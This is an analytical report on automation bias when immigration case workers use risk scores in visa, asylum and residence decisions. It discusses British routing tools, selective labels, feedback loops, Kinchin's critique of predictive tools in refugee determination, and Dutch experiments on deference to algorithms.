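# Automation bias in visa, asylum and residence decisions made with a risk score

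## What a risk score does in an immigration case and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, so that the person using it repeats its errors. Most research on it comes from aviation and industrial process control. Automation bias matters in immigration because many authorities now run applications through software before a case worker opens the file. The software attaches a risk score, which is a number, colour, category or flag that represents the expected risk, complexity or priority of the case. In this report, "case worker" means any official who decides a case or recommends its outcome, including consular and asylum officers.

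Risk scores appeal to immigration authorities largely because of the number of applications they handle. The British visa service handled about 2.9 million in 2015/16, according to *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the country's then chief inspector of borders and immigration. *Automating Immigration and Asylum* (Ozkul, 2023) mapped automated tools across Europe, including partly automated residence processing in Sweden and dialect recognition for asylum seekers in Germany. Humans took part in every practice it mapped, to varying degrees. Authorities usually point to this human involvement when critics raise concerns about the software, but it doesn't show whether the person would have made the same decision without the software.

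### One application and three places for a score

Nadia is an invented applicant, a 34-year-old teacher who wants to spend three weeks with her sister in Leeds and has never been to Britain. She fills in an online form, pays the fee, gives her biometric data at a visa application centre and hands over bank statements, a letter from her school and her sister's invitation. Staff send the papers to a decision-making centre, where a clerk loads the case and software classifies it. A case worker then decides whether she gets a visa in her passport or a refusal notice.

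The case worker has to judge whether Nadia is a genuine visitor who will leave on time, keep to permitted activities and pay her way. Nadia must provide the evidence, as Neal (2023) explained in *An inspection of visit visa operations*. *Visit guidance* (2026), which the Home Office (the British interior ministry) issues to its staff, sets the standard of proof as the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

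The British tool compares phone numbers with a list taken from earlier fraudulent applications. According to the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023), it can report a match on the last nine digits alone, so staff must check the rest of the number by hand. Suppose Nadia's number has the same last nine digits as a fraudster's in another country, and the tool wrongly reports a match. The effect on her depends on where the result enters the process.

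A risk score may simply appear on the case worker's screen, as the colours of Britain's former streaming tool did. The case worker sees "high risk" before reading the file. They don't have to follow the label, but an applicant's cash deposits that might have passed as private tutoring income can now look like money borrowed to inflate a balance.

The score may instead decide who handles the file, how quickly, and which checks they run. Software that does this is called a routing tool. Britain's current tool sends "complex" visit applications to a more senior grade of staff and lets a junior grade handle "non-complex" ones. Under the 2020 rules that Neal described, an applicant needed three of four favourable attributes to count as non-complex: certain recent travel or European residence, a trip costing no more than a tenth of annual income, two years in work, and a stay of under a month.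 Nadia has three of these. The 2023 version uses more attributes, but a match to a risk profile or the fraud list overrides them. Even if staff discover that the phone match is false, her file goes to the senior grade under the Home Office's instructions.

This routing has consequences even if nobody looks at the label. Neal's inspectors heard of daily targets of 40 to 50 applications for the junior grade and 25 for the senior one. Assuming a working day of seven and a half hours, that gives junior case workers about 9 to 11 minutes a file and senior ones 18. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, the Home Office concluded 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days and only 50% of the complex ones. Junior case workers can grant a visa but not refuse one, so they have to pass a file upwards if they have doubts. The Home Office forbids case workers to base their assessment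 on the routing, yet it gives the senior grade access to the risk profiles so that they understand why a file reached them. Since April 2025 it has applied similar routing to marriage and family visas, under its *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)* (2025), and to refugee family reunion, under a separate *Complexity application routing solution* (2025).

Finally, the software may recommend an outcome. Nadia's case worker would then see "refuse" and would have to take an extra step to decide otherwise, for example writing a justification or finding a supervisor. A human decision that departs from the software's rating or recommendation is called an override. The Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses in detention decisions, is one tool that recommends an outcome.

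One tool can do several of these things at once, which makes it harder to fix. For example, hiding a risk colour from the case worker stops it from shaping how they read the file, but the case still gets only the nine minutes allotted on the basis of that colour.

### The biases by name

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. A case worker who accepts a phone match that is right 99 times in 100 may be using time sensibly. Reliance becomes bias when the case worker trusts the tool more than its record justifies, or keeps trusting it despite clear evidence in the file that it is wrong.

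Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the case worker refuses Nadia as a suspected fraudster even though the full phone number on the form shows a different country code. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, another applicant's file is labelled non-complex, and the case worker issues the visa without noticing that the sums on the bank statement are wrong.

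People often confuse *confirmation bias* with automation bias. Confirmation bias means looking for and crediting evidence that fits a first impression, which a score can supply. Bolt described it in visa work as an unconscious reluctance to look for evidence that contradicts the rating, or to give such evidence proper weight. The clinical paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains that a clinician with automation bias accepts the machine's guidance and stops searching, while one with confirmation bias may keep searching but favour evidence that fits the first impression. A rule requiring more time per file would not obviously help a case worker who already spends twenty minutes on Nadia's file collecting reasons to distrust it. The same paper reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. If that carries over to visas, low-risk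 ratings deserve at least as much scrutiny as high-risk ones.

The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is giving automated output less weight than its reliability warrants, typically after seeing the machine fail. For example, a case worker who has seen three false phone matches in a week might dismiss a fourth that is real. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a human could in principle establish the truth, and have mostly discussed aversion in forecasting people's behaviour. Deciding a visit visa application involves both kinds of task, because the case worker must judge whether a bank statement is forged and predict whether the applicant will go home. The literature therefore doesn't clearly predict which tendency will be stronger.

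*Selective adherence* means following automated advice mainly when it matches a stereotype or existing opinion. A case worker who believes that young single men from one country overstay may follow a red flag on their files but dismiss the same flag on the file of a retired couple from another country. Averaged over all files, the case worker may seem neither too trusting nor too sceptical.

### Why agreement proves nothing

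An authority cannot tell whether its staff defer to a risk score by counting how often the two agree. Suppose two offices have identical records, each showing 95% agreement. Case workers in the first office decide every file before the score appears, and the score is good enough to reach the same answer, while those in the second copy the score.

Officers' decisions and the software's ratings can also agree often by chance, regardless of skill or obedience, when most applications are granted and most are rated low risk. If an office granted 95% of applications and the software independently rated 95% as low risk, the two would agree on about 90.5% of files (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05).

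Bolt warned that the streaming tool might become a de facto decision-making tool. The Home Office, in its reply *HO Response Entry Clearance Operations Croydon and Istanbul*, rejected the conclusion that the rating determines how a case worker decides. Figures on how often ratings and decisions match do not settle the dispute, because they fit either position.

Frequent overrides do not show that the human check works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of research on officials who supervise software, concludes that people typically misjudge when and how to depart from algorithmic advice. Officials who override the software in 20% of cases may be correcting its mistakes or adding their own.

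### The measure that separates them

What does distinguish a good score from an obedient case worker is behaviour on the files where the score is wrong. The comparison needs the same files without any score:

effect of automation bias = error rate with a wrong score − error rate on the same files with no score

In an invented example, researchers prepare 200 files with known correct answers and attach a wrong risk score to each. Case workers who see no score get 20% of the files wrong (40 files), while comparable case workers who see the wrong scores get 35% wrong (70 files). The effect of the wrong scores is the difference, 15 percentage points or 30 files. Quoting the 35% alone would attribute to the software mistakes that people make without it. Both groups must judge the same files, because software tends to fail on unusual cases that people also find hard.

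Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran a comparison of this sort with 120 Australian medical students. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. After a false alarm, students left out a safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios, against 7.4% with no software, a commission effect of 56.9 percentage points. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, they missed it in 77.8% of scenarios, against 49.1% with no software, an omission effect of 28.7 points. The students had a drug reference and instructions to check the alerts against it. The same design could be used to study visa offices, but these percentages should not be applied to them, because the participants were students using a simulated system. Each faulty scenario also combined a false alarm with a missed danger,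 so part of the omission effect may come from distraction.

In the same experiment, correct alerts cut missed dangers from 49.1% to 8.3%. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still reduce mistakes overall. To continue the invented example, suppose the score is right on 900 files in 1,000, and that a right score lowers the error rate from 20% to 12% while a wrong one raises it to 35%. The office makes 200 errors without the score and 143 with it (108 on the rightly scored files and 35 on the others). But for the people behind the 100 wrongly scored files, the chance of an error has risen from 20% to 35%. In immigration it also matters which way the score was wrong, since a false alarm can lead to a wrongful refusal and a false reassurance to a wrongful grant, and an average over both would hide who is harmed.

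It is harder to decide whether a score is "wrong" when it is a forecast than when it is a phone match, which is either true or false. If the software puts Nadia in a group of whom 10% overstay, her going home on time doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Researchers therefore build files in which the facts determine the right answer, or find cases where a technical fault made the software display a different score from the one its formula should have given.

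### Selective labels and the refusals nobody checks

Outside an experiment, the correct answer often can never be known. The authority may find out if Nadia gets her visa and overstays, but if it refuses her, nobody will learn whether she would have gone home. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome that a model learns from or an evaluator checks against. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail, where judges observe misconduct before trial only among the defendants they release.

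*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the problem as Y = D × Y\*. In visa terms, Y\* is 1 if the person would break the conditions of the visa and 0 if not, D is 1 if the case worker grants the visa and 0 if not, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y is 0 for everyone refused, whatever their Y\*, so the record doesn't show whether they would have complied. In an invented example, an office grants 700 of 1,000 applications, and 35 of those visitors break the conditions by overstaying. The data are consistent with any true rate among applicants from 3.5%, if all 300 refused applicants would have complied, to 33.5%, if none would have.

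More data of the same kind does not close the gap, because a model trained on the outcomes of granted visas learns about people whom a case worker had already trusted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes this point about human decisions generally. Case workers may also react to things that are never recorded, such as an awkward answer in an interview, so refused and admitted applicants can differ even when their recorded details match. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still treats such unrecorded differences as compounding the difficulty. It reaches exact estimates only by assuming, among other things, that the recorded details explain whose outcomes are known.

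Neal found that Britain's list of nationalities open to closer scrutiny drew on asylum claims and on rates of refusal for false statements or deception. A wrongful refusal on those grounds would therefore count as evidence of risk. One routing profile was based on the finding that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa, so about 94% had not.

The errors an authority discovers are therefore mostly cases where it was too lenient. An overstayer leaves a trace, while a wrongly refused visitor stays abroad and perhaps pays for another application. A judicial review in the Upper Tribunal concerned a 58-year-old widow from Gaziantep in Turkey, who was living in a converted shipping container after the 2023 earthquakes. Her five applications to visit her family had all been refused. Whether or not those refusals were correct, a court examined them because she persisted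 and sued.

### Visa, asylum and residence decisions

The kind of decision affects how likely a mistake is to be discovered and how much harm it does. In a visit visa case, the applicant must convince the case worker, so a score that raises doubt can be enough to lead to a refusal. A mistaken refusal usually means missing a wedding, funeral or business trip. Appeal rights are limited. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *Family Visits Inspection* (2015) recorded that Britain had removed the full right of appeal for family visitors, leaving only human rights and race discrimination grounds. The Home Office had been processing 40,000 to 50,000 family visitor appeals a year.

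Asylum claimants also have to prove their case, but officials generally share the duty to establish the facts, and many countries ask only for a reasonable likelihood of persecution. A wrongful refusal can send someone back to face prison or death. Most asylum systems allow an appeal to a court or tribunal, sometimes on a very short timetable. In asylum cases, software often supplies evidence, such as a report on the claimant's dialect. Ozkul notes that such a report cannot by itself justify rejection, but a decision maker may still rely on it too heavily.

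Residence decisions depend more on documents, such as proof of a marriage, an income or years of lawful stay. The applicant normally has to prove these facts, but the burden commonly moves to the authority when it alleges fraud or wants to withdraw a permit. The applicant may already have a home, a job and children in the country. Appeal rights vary by permit and tend to be wider when the decision affects family life. An applicant who is already in the country can also find a lawyer more easily than Nadia can from abroad.

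## How a score could change a case worker's decision, in theory

A red rating on Nadia's application could lead to a refusal in two ways. It could convince her case worker that she probably won't go home, or it could leave the case worker's opinion of her unchanged but make granting the visa more work than refusing it. A better explanation of the score might correct a mistaken belief, but it wouldn't reduce the work of overriding the rating.

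An accurate score should change some case workers' decisions, so a result is evidence for one of the mechanisms only if sensible use of the same score would not produce it.

### Anchoring and selective search

Anchoring is people's tendency to start from the first figure or label they see and adjust too little afterwards. Nadia's case worker sees "high risk" and starts out thinking Nadia is probably not a genuine visitor. Her teaching job and her sister's invitation then move the case worker closer to granting the visa. But the case worker stops adjusting once the judgement feels acceptable, and ends up more suspicious than if they had read the same documents without a rating.

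Researchers could test for anchoring by changing when case workers see the rating. It carries the same information whether it comes first or last, so someone using it sensibly should reach the same decision either way. Half the case workers could see the rating before the file, and the other half only after writing down a provisional view. If the first group refused more red-rated files, that would fit anchoring, but people also tend to stick to a view they have written down, which would produce a similar gap. A rating that participants know is random avoids this problem because it carries no information, so any pull towards it must come from anchoring. If neither the order nor a random rating makes a difference, anchoring is not the explanation.

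Confirmation bias would take the form of selective search, which starts once the case worker opens the file. The case worker turns first to the pages where something might be wrong, and most honest applicants' files contain an oddity if one looks long enough. The case worker can then cite Nadia's cash deposits in the refusal notice without mentioning the rating, and may sincerely believe that the rating played no part.

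A red rating can also be a good reason to read more carefully, so extra checking is weak evidence of bias. Suppose researchers plant five reassuring facts and five worrying ones in a file and record which ones case workers find with and without a red rating. If the rating only makes them more thorough, they should find more of both kinds. If they find more of the worrying facts and fewer of the reassuring ones, the rating has made their search selective.

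Asking case workers afterwards what they read is a poor substitute for recording it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared.

### Attention under time pressure

Much of the theory of automation bias comes from cockpit research. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, describes a test with 80 students. She, Mosier and Mark Burdick also published the results in 1999. Each student flew simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

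The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the map or gauges, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, or 65%. This second figure has no baseline because the other students had no aid to follow. Overall, students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with about 84 without it.

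These students underestimated the machine's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. An office that surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of the software could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that it has no problem with automation bias.

The students who followed the computer's wrong instructions may not have looked at the gauges, which would have shown the error, or they may have looked and given the gauges too little weight. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine an airliner whose computer indicated a problem with one engine while its gauges indicated a problem with the other. Every question stated how reliable each source was. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Skitka also found no general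 preference for the computer in two more scenarios, set in a car and a nuclear power station, and concluded that people who follow bad automated advice have mostly failed to check anything else.

That may be right, but it is a generous reading of the scenarios. The students had nothing else to do and could compare two printed percentages. Nadia's payslip has no reliability figure on it, and a case worker could look at it and still discount it because the label is red. Another of Skitka's experiments also fits poorly with her conclusion, because telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce the number of wrong ones they followed. Either the students ignored the order to check, or failing to check was not the whole problem.

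In the car and power station scenarios, only one source, either the computer or the gauges, indicated that action was needed, and the students tended to follow that source. In the power station, this tendency was stronger when doing nothing might release radiation. A case worker who sees a red rating is expected to do something about a threat, while one who sees a green rating can carry on. Case workers might therefore follow a red label more than its accuracy justifies because it is an alarm, and they would do the same with a red note from a colleague. This is speculative, since granting a visa is also an action.

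Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the research and tried to explain these errors through attention. They found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. In a visa office with a long queue and software that has usually been right, a case worker might save time by reading less of the files that the rating seems to have settled, since reading the papers is the slowest part of the job. At UK visa centres, daily targets and unequal checks on files with different ratings would add to the temptation.

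Unlike anchoring on a red label, reliance under time pressure would do much of its harm on green files, where nothing prompts a second look. Researchers could test this by keeping the files and ratings the same and varying how long case workers have for each file. If a wrong rating does as much harm with forty minutes per file as with nine, time pressure is not the cause. Some extra reliance in the nine-minute group would be reasonable, because rushed case workers have less evidence of their own. Skipping a quick and decisive check, such as comparing the full phone number on Nadia's form with the one on the fraud list, is harder to excuse.

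### What an override costs

The case worker might finish Nadia's file convinced that she is a genuine visitor and refuse her anyway. Agreeing with the software can take one click, while an override may take extra work, like the written reasons that the British enforcement tool IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) demands from officials who reject its recommendations. Then there is the risk of blame. If the case worker overrides a red rating and Nadia overstays, the record shows who let her in, whereas a wrongful refusal rarely comes to light. From the case worker's side:

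cost of an override = effort + (chance that she overstays × blame if she does)

The effort is certain even when the chance of an overstay is tiny, and the benefit of getting it right goes mostly to Nadia.

Under this mechanism, the rating changes the case worker's decision but not their belief about the applicant, which makes it fairly easy to distinguish from anchoring. Researchers could ask case workers for a confidential estimate of how likely the applicant is to overstay, just before they record the decision. If a red rating does not change the estimates but refusals still rise, the burden of overriding the rating is a likely reason. Researchers could then require one group to give written reasons only for overrides, and another to give them for every decision. If both groups override equally often, the paperwork is not deterring them.

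There is some evidence that people use machines to avoid responsibility. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, but it comes from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the task. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), a paper on decision software and responsibility inside organisations, cites a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl which implies that people can shift blame more easily onto a machine than onto another person.

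If the problem is that people shed responsibility, holding them accountable should help. Adensamer and her co-authors cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which it did. But in a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the researchers made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious people tend both to feel accountable and to check. It probably also matters what people are accountable for, because having to explain every departure from the software gives a case worker a reason to agree with it, while having to defend the accuracy of every decision gives them a reason to check.

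### Management's tool

Adensamer and colleagues point out that employees often have no say in adopting the software they use, while their employer expects faster decisions and still holds them responsible for the results. A case worker in that position could take the score as a statement of what the office wants, because managers bought the tool and perhaps told staff that it draws on intelligence they can't see. Overriding the score would then mean questioning the managers, so the case worker would agree with it out of loyalty or caution, without asking whether it is right.

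Some of this deference could be sensible, because the ministry may know more than the case worker. An experiment would therefore have to hold accuracy constant. Case workers could see the same rating with the same stated error rate, described to some as the ministry's official assessment and to others as a contractor's trial product. Higher agreement under the official label would show that authority explains some of the deference, while the lack of such an increase would be evidence against this mechanism.

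In theory, case workers could either defer to a risk score or resist it. Adensamer and her co-authors describe research by Christin on courts and newsrooms where managers praised new software and employees avoided it as far as they could. They also cite a case in which people with little say accepted the software's decisions without question. If a minister is enthusiastic about a tool, case workers in one visa office might obey it while those in another quietly resist it.

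The paper also describes a "responsibility vacuum", in which developers, managers, data staff and users all contribute to a decision and nobody is clearly responsible for it. In a visa office this could strengthen any of the other mechanisms, for example if the case worker assumes that somebody tested the tool while the developer expects the case worker to catch its mistakes.

### When a case worker should follow the score

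All this can make any agreement with software look suspicious, which is unfair to case workers. Software can draw on the behaviour of thousands of earlier visitors, and nobody can learn that from a single file. How far a case worker should move towards a score depends on how much it adds to what they already know, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

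The prior odds express how likely something is to be true before the new evidence is considered, and the posterior odds express how likely it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how likely the evidence is if that thing is true, divided by how likely the evidence is if it is false.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applicants like Nadia are not genuine visitors, so the prior odds that she is not genuine are 1 to 9. Nadia has a weak financial record, as do 80% of the non-genuine applicants (80 people) and 20% of the genuine ones (180 people). This gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9. The probability that she is not a genuine visitor is therefore 80 out of 260, or about 31%. On the balance of probabilities, Nadia is a genuine visitor and should get her visa.

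Then the case worker notices a red rating. Suppose the software gives red to everyone with a weak financial record and to nobody else. The red group is the same 260 people, of whom 80 are not genuine, so the rating adds no information and the probability is still 31%. But a case worker who treats the rating as a second, independent warning, worth a factor of 3, multiplies the odds again. The odds become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%, and Nadia is refused because the case worker has counted her bank statement against her twice.

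If the rating had come from separate information, 57% could have been correct. For example, the software might ignore finances and look at border records, and among people with weak finances it might give a red rating to 60% of the non-genuine and 20% of the genuine. That would be 48 non-genuine and 36 genuine people, so 48 of the 84 people rated red, or 57%, would be non-genuine. The case worker would see the same colour and reason in the same way, but this time the probability would be right. The only difference is the information that went into the rating, which can't be seen from the decision itself.

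Most real ratings probably fall between these extremes, repeating part of the file and adding some new information. In Nadia's case, the new information would have to multiply the odds by 2.25 to bring them from 4/9 to even. If it multiplies them by less, she should still get the visa. Even a careful case worker cannot work out this factor if they see only a colour.

Researchers could easily test for double counting by telling half the case workers that a red rating comes only from the bank statement in front of them, and the other half that it comes from border records they can't see. Sensible case workers would change their judgment in response to the rating only if they were in the second group. If both groups change their judgment equally, they are double counting. If neither group does, and the border records are informative, they are showing algorithm aversion.

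### How refusals become data

A refusal can also affect people who apply later. If a score influences decisions, and the authority uses those decisions to build or revise the next score, earlier mistakes can be repeated and reinforced. How this happens depends on what the authority counts as evidence of risk.

One loop runs through the refusals. Suppose that case workers with no software would refuse 10% of applicants of a certain nationality. The authority then introduces a score based on last year's refusal rate, and its influence adds half of that rate to what case workers would have refused anyway:

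this year's refusal rate = 10% + (0.5 × last year's refusal rate)

Suppose the score adds half of last year's refusal rate to a base rate of 10%. Refusals then rise from 10% to 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, and level off at 20%. The refusal rate doubles even though the applicants haven't changed. If the score added only a fifth of last year's rate, refusals would level off at 12.5%. The loop can therefore settle at a wrong level instead of growing without limit, and managers may take the steady figures as a sign that the score is accurate.

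Officials can create the same loop without machine learning if they revise a list of risky nationalities every year from refusal statistics. Britain's list drew partly on such statistics. The loop can also affect a single applicant. If Nadia's refusal counts against her when she applies again, the second case worker may treat the first one's mistake as a new reason to doubt her.

The other feedback loop arises when a model is trained on later breaches of visa conditions. The selective labels problem affects this loop too, although it looks safer because overstaying is a fact about the visitor and a refusal is only an official's opinion. If a score leads case workers to refuse nearly everyone in a group, the group has almost no chance to build a good record, so a mistaken high risk rating can last for years. Alternatively, case workers might admit only the strongest few applicants from the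 group, nearly all of whom go home. A model trained on those few would underestimate the risk among the rest.

Enforcement can distort the breach figures as well. Two groups of 1,000 admitted visitors might each include 50 overstayers. If officials follow up the red-rated group and find 80% of its overstayers, but find only 40% in the other group, they will record 40 breaches against 20. The red-rated group will then appear twice as risky, and its next score will lead officials to follow it up again.

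An authority could detect the first loop by switching the score off for a random share of applications, then training one model on the decisions made with the score and another on those made without it. If the two models rate the same people differently, the old score has influenced the new one. This test isn't enough for the loop that runs through breaches, because neither set shows how refused applicants would have behaved. The authority would also need to see how some people with unfavourable scores behave after admission.

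### Kinchin's argument about refugee decisions

In asylum cases the data problem is worse. A refused claimant may go home and face persecution that no official ever hears about, and no one learns whether a claimant who received protection would have been harmed at home. Past decisions are therefore often the only outcomes available. Niamh Kinchin, a legal scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia, relies heavily on this problem in *The Human in the Feedback Loop* (2024). She argues that software which predicts outcomes is poorly suited to refugee status determination and could quietly raise the standard of proof.

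An asylum claimant must show a well-founded fear of persecution, usually with few documents. Kinchin first argues, following the refugee law scholar Hilary Evans Cameron, that the decision-maker therefore looks for the best explanation of incomplete evidence, which philosophers call abductive reasoning. The decision-maker keeps doubtful facts under consideration until the end, then weighs everything together and gives the claimant the benefit of any remaining doubt. Predictive software, by contrast, mostly works by induction, generalising from past cases.

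This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because it uses "induction" in two senses. In Evans Cameron's sense, an inductive reasoner builds only on facts that the evidence has established and drops the rest. Many statistical models instead weigh all the recorded details at once, without requiring proof of any of them. A person can also use a figure that software produced by induction while looking for the best explanation, much as a doctor uses a blood test. Part of her objection still holds, because a database might record a claimant's conversion to Christianity as "yes" or "no" even when the conversion is the main point in dispute. The model will then process the entry as settled fact unless its designers found a way to record the doubt.

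Kinchin also objects that the software learns from the past while fear of persecution concerns the future. But this objection applies to human decision-makers too, since they also predict from the past, for example from reports of how a government treated people who returned. The objection is stronger when a country changes suddenly, because a person can read about a coup and set the old cases aside that morning, while a model goes on using them until someone retrains it. It is also stronger for unusual claims, since a model trained on thousands of cases from one war may have learned little about a feud over one family in a peaceful region.

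Her strongest point is that the software learns how judges tend to decide. She describes a study by Chen and Eagle of more than 500,000 American asylum decisions over 32 years, which predicted outcomes with 82% accuracy using inputs that included the judge's gender, the judge's law school graduation year and the weather. Another study, by Dunn and colleagues, tried to predict outcomes from only the judge's identity and the claimant's nationality, and found that the most predictable judges tended to hold fewer hearings before deciding. Models like these can help expose bias in the courts. Using them to advise decision-makers would be dangerous, because it would repeat the refusal loop with much higher stakes. A forecast of "refuse" is evidence of what judges tend to do, and very weak evidence of the danger the claimant faces.

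None of the studies she reviewed explicitly took its case characteristics from the legal definition of a refugee. Simple facts such as religion or family size could therefore replace the legal test.

Kinchin worries that claimants would face a higher standard of proof. If the software reports that 70% of similar claims failed, a decision-maker used to the balance of probabilities might take that as a reason to refuse. But Australian law requires only a "real chance" of persecution and British law a "reasonable degree of likelihood", and a 30% risk of persecution would easily meet either standard. The 30% success rate doesn't measure that risk anyway. Kinchin's worry is therefore justified if decision-makers read the forecast in this way. Researchers could test whether they do by giving them claims that only just meet the legal standard, with and without the forecast, and seeing whether it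 reduces the number they accept.

Other uses of software might have different effects. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020) suggest that AI could make decision-makers less sure of their conclusions by showing them how uncertain their predictions are. They warn that this would only hurt claimants under present systems, in which decision-makers resolve doubt at the claimant's expense. By the same logic, it should help claimants wherever officials actually give them the benefit of the doubt. Kinchin doesn't reject every use of AI. In an earlier article, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination*, she and Davoud Mougouei accepted that it might help decision-makers assess credibility.

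Her remedy is less convincing than her diagnosis. *The ‘life-changing’ risks of AI replacing human reasoning* (Tse, 2025) quotes her as saying, "A human decision-maker must always retain final control." But a case worker can have final control and still count the same bank statement twice, or refuse Nadia because an override would take half the afternoon.

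## Controlled experiments on officials and members of the public

Experiments can show whether people defer to a score, resist it or use it only when it suits them, because researchers set the score and choose who sees it. In these experiments, Dutch civil servants chose which teacher to dismiss, American cadets sorted friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and Italian and German bankers decided whom to lend to, all with advice from software. None of them judged a visa, asylum or residence application, so the results apply to immigration case workers only as far as the tasks are alike.

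### Three Dutch experiments about a teacher's job

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a secondary school. The school could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year, and participants had to decide whose contract to end. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so members of the public could plausibly face such a decision.

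Each teacher had a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score that predicted her future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers told all participants that the score had proved 95% accurate. They told about half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and the rest that consultants had.

The written evaluations were the warning signal. The teacher with a 4 never had the worst evaluation, and in some versions she had the best of the three, so anyone who dismissed her was following the score despite the other evidence. The scenario drew on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good reputation.

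| Experiment | Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer when software produced the score | Dismissed her when consultants produced it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

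In the first two experiments combined, participants followed software and consultants at similar rates, 11.1% and 10.5% respectively. The interval for the odds ratio is 0.77 to 1.48, where 1 would mean that they followed both equally often. If the true rate for consultants is 10.5%, the rate for software could be anywhere from about 8% to 15%. It is therefore unlikely that participants follow software much more often than consultants, but the experiments don't rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

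The civil servants followed the software less often than the consultants, and the timing probably explains much of this. The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, using an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the participants named this case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms at all, the two rates were closer, at 6.9% against 8.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample was older than the Dutch civil service, with an average age of 55, and only 28.5% were women.

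### Did a Moroccan surname change the result?

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and for the others she had a typical Dutch name. The researchers analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent.

Members of the public dismissed her in 12.3% of cases when she was named El Amrani and in 8.6% when she had a Dutch name, an odds ratio of 1.50. This is fairly weak evidence of a difference, because if the name had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time. The result passes the 5% threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. The researchers could justify that test because they had registered their prediction in advance.

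When the score supposedly came from consultants, participants dismissed El Amrani in 12.9% of cases and the Dutch-named teacher in 6.2%. When it supposedly came from software, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow both kinds of advice selectively, because the difference between the two sources is small enough to be due to chance. That reasoning is statistically fair, but the gap of one percentage point between the teachers when software produced the score is very weak evidence that people follow software selectively.

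The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing El Amrani in 5.0% of cases and the Dutch-named teacher in 8.3%. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, which is the explanation the researchers prefer. But the participants belonged to a survey panel with links to the government and may have wanted to look fair, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

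Other experiments give some support for selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe American experiments by Green and Chen, in which lay people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed the software more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, the software's prediction barely changed anyone's decision, even when the researchers paid people for being right.

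### Why "no more than a human expert" isn't "no undue deference"

The Dutch experiments compared advice from software with the same advice from people. Everybody in them received advice, so the results don't rule out that officials defer too much to software.

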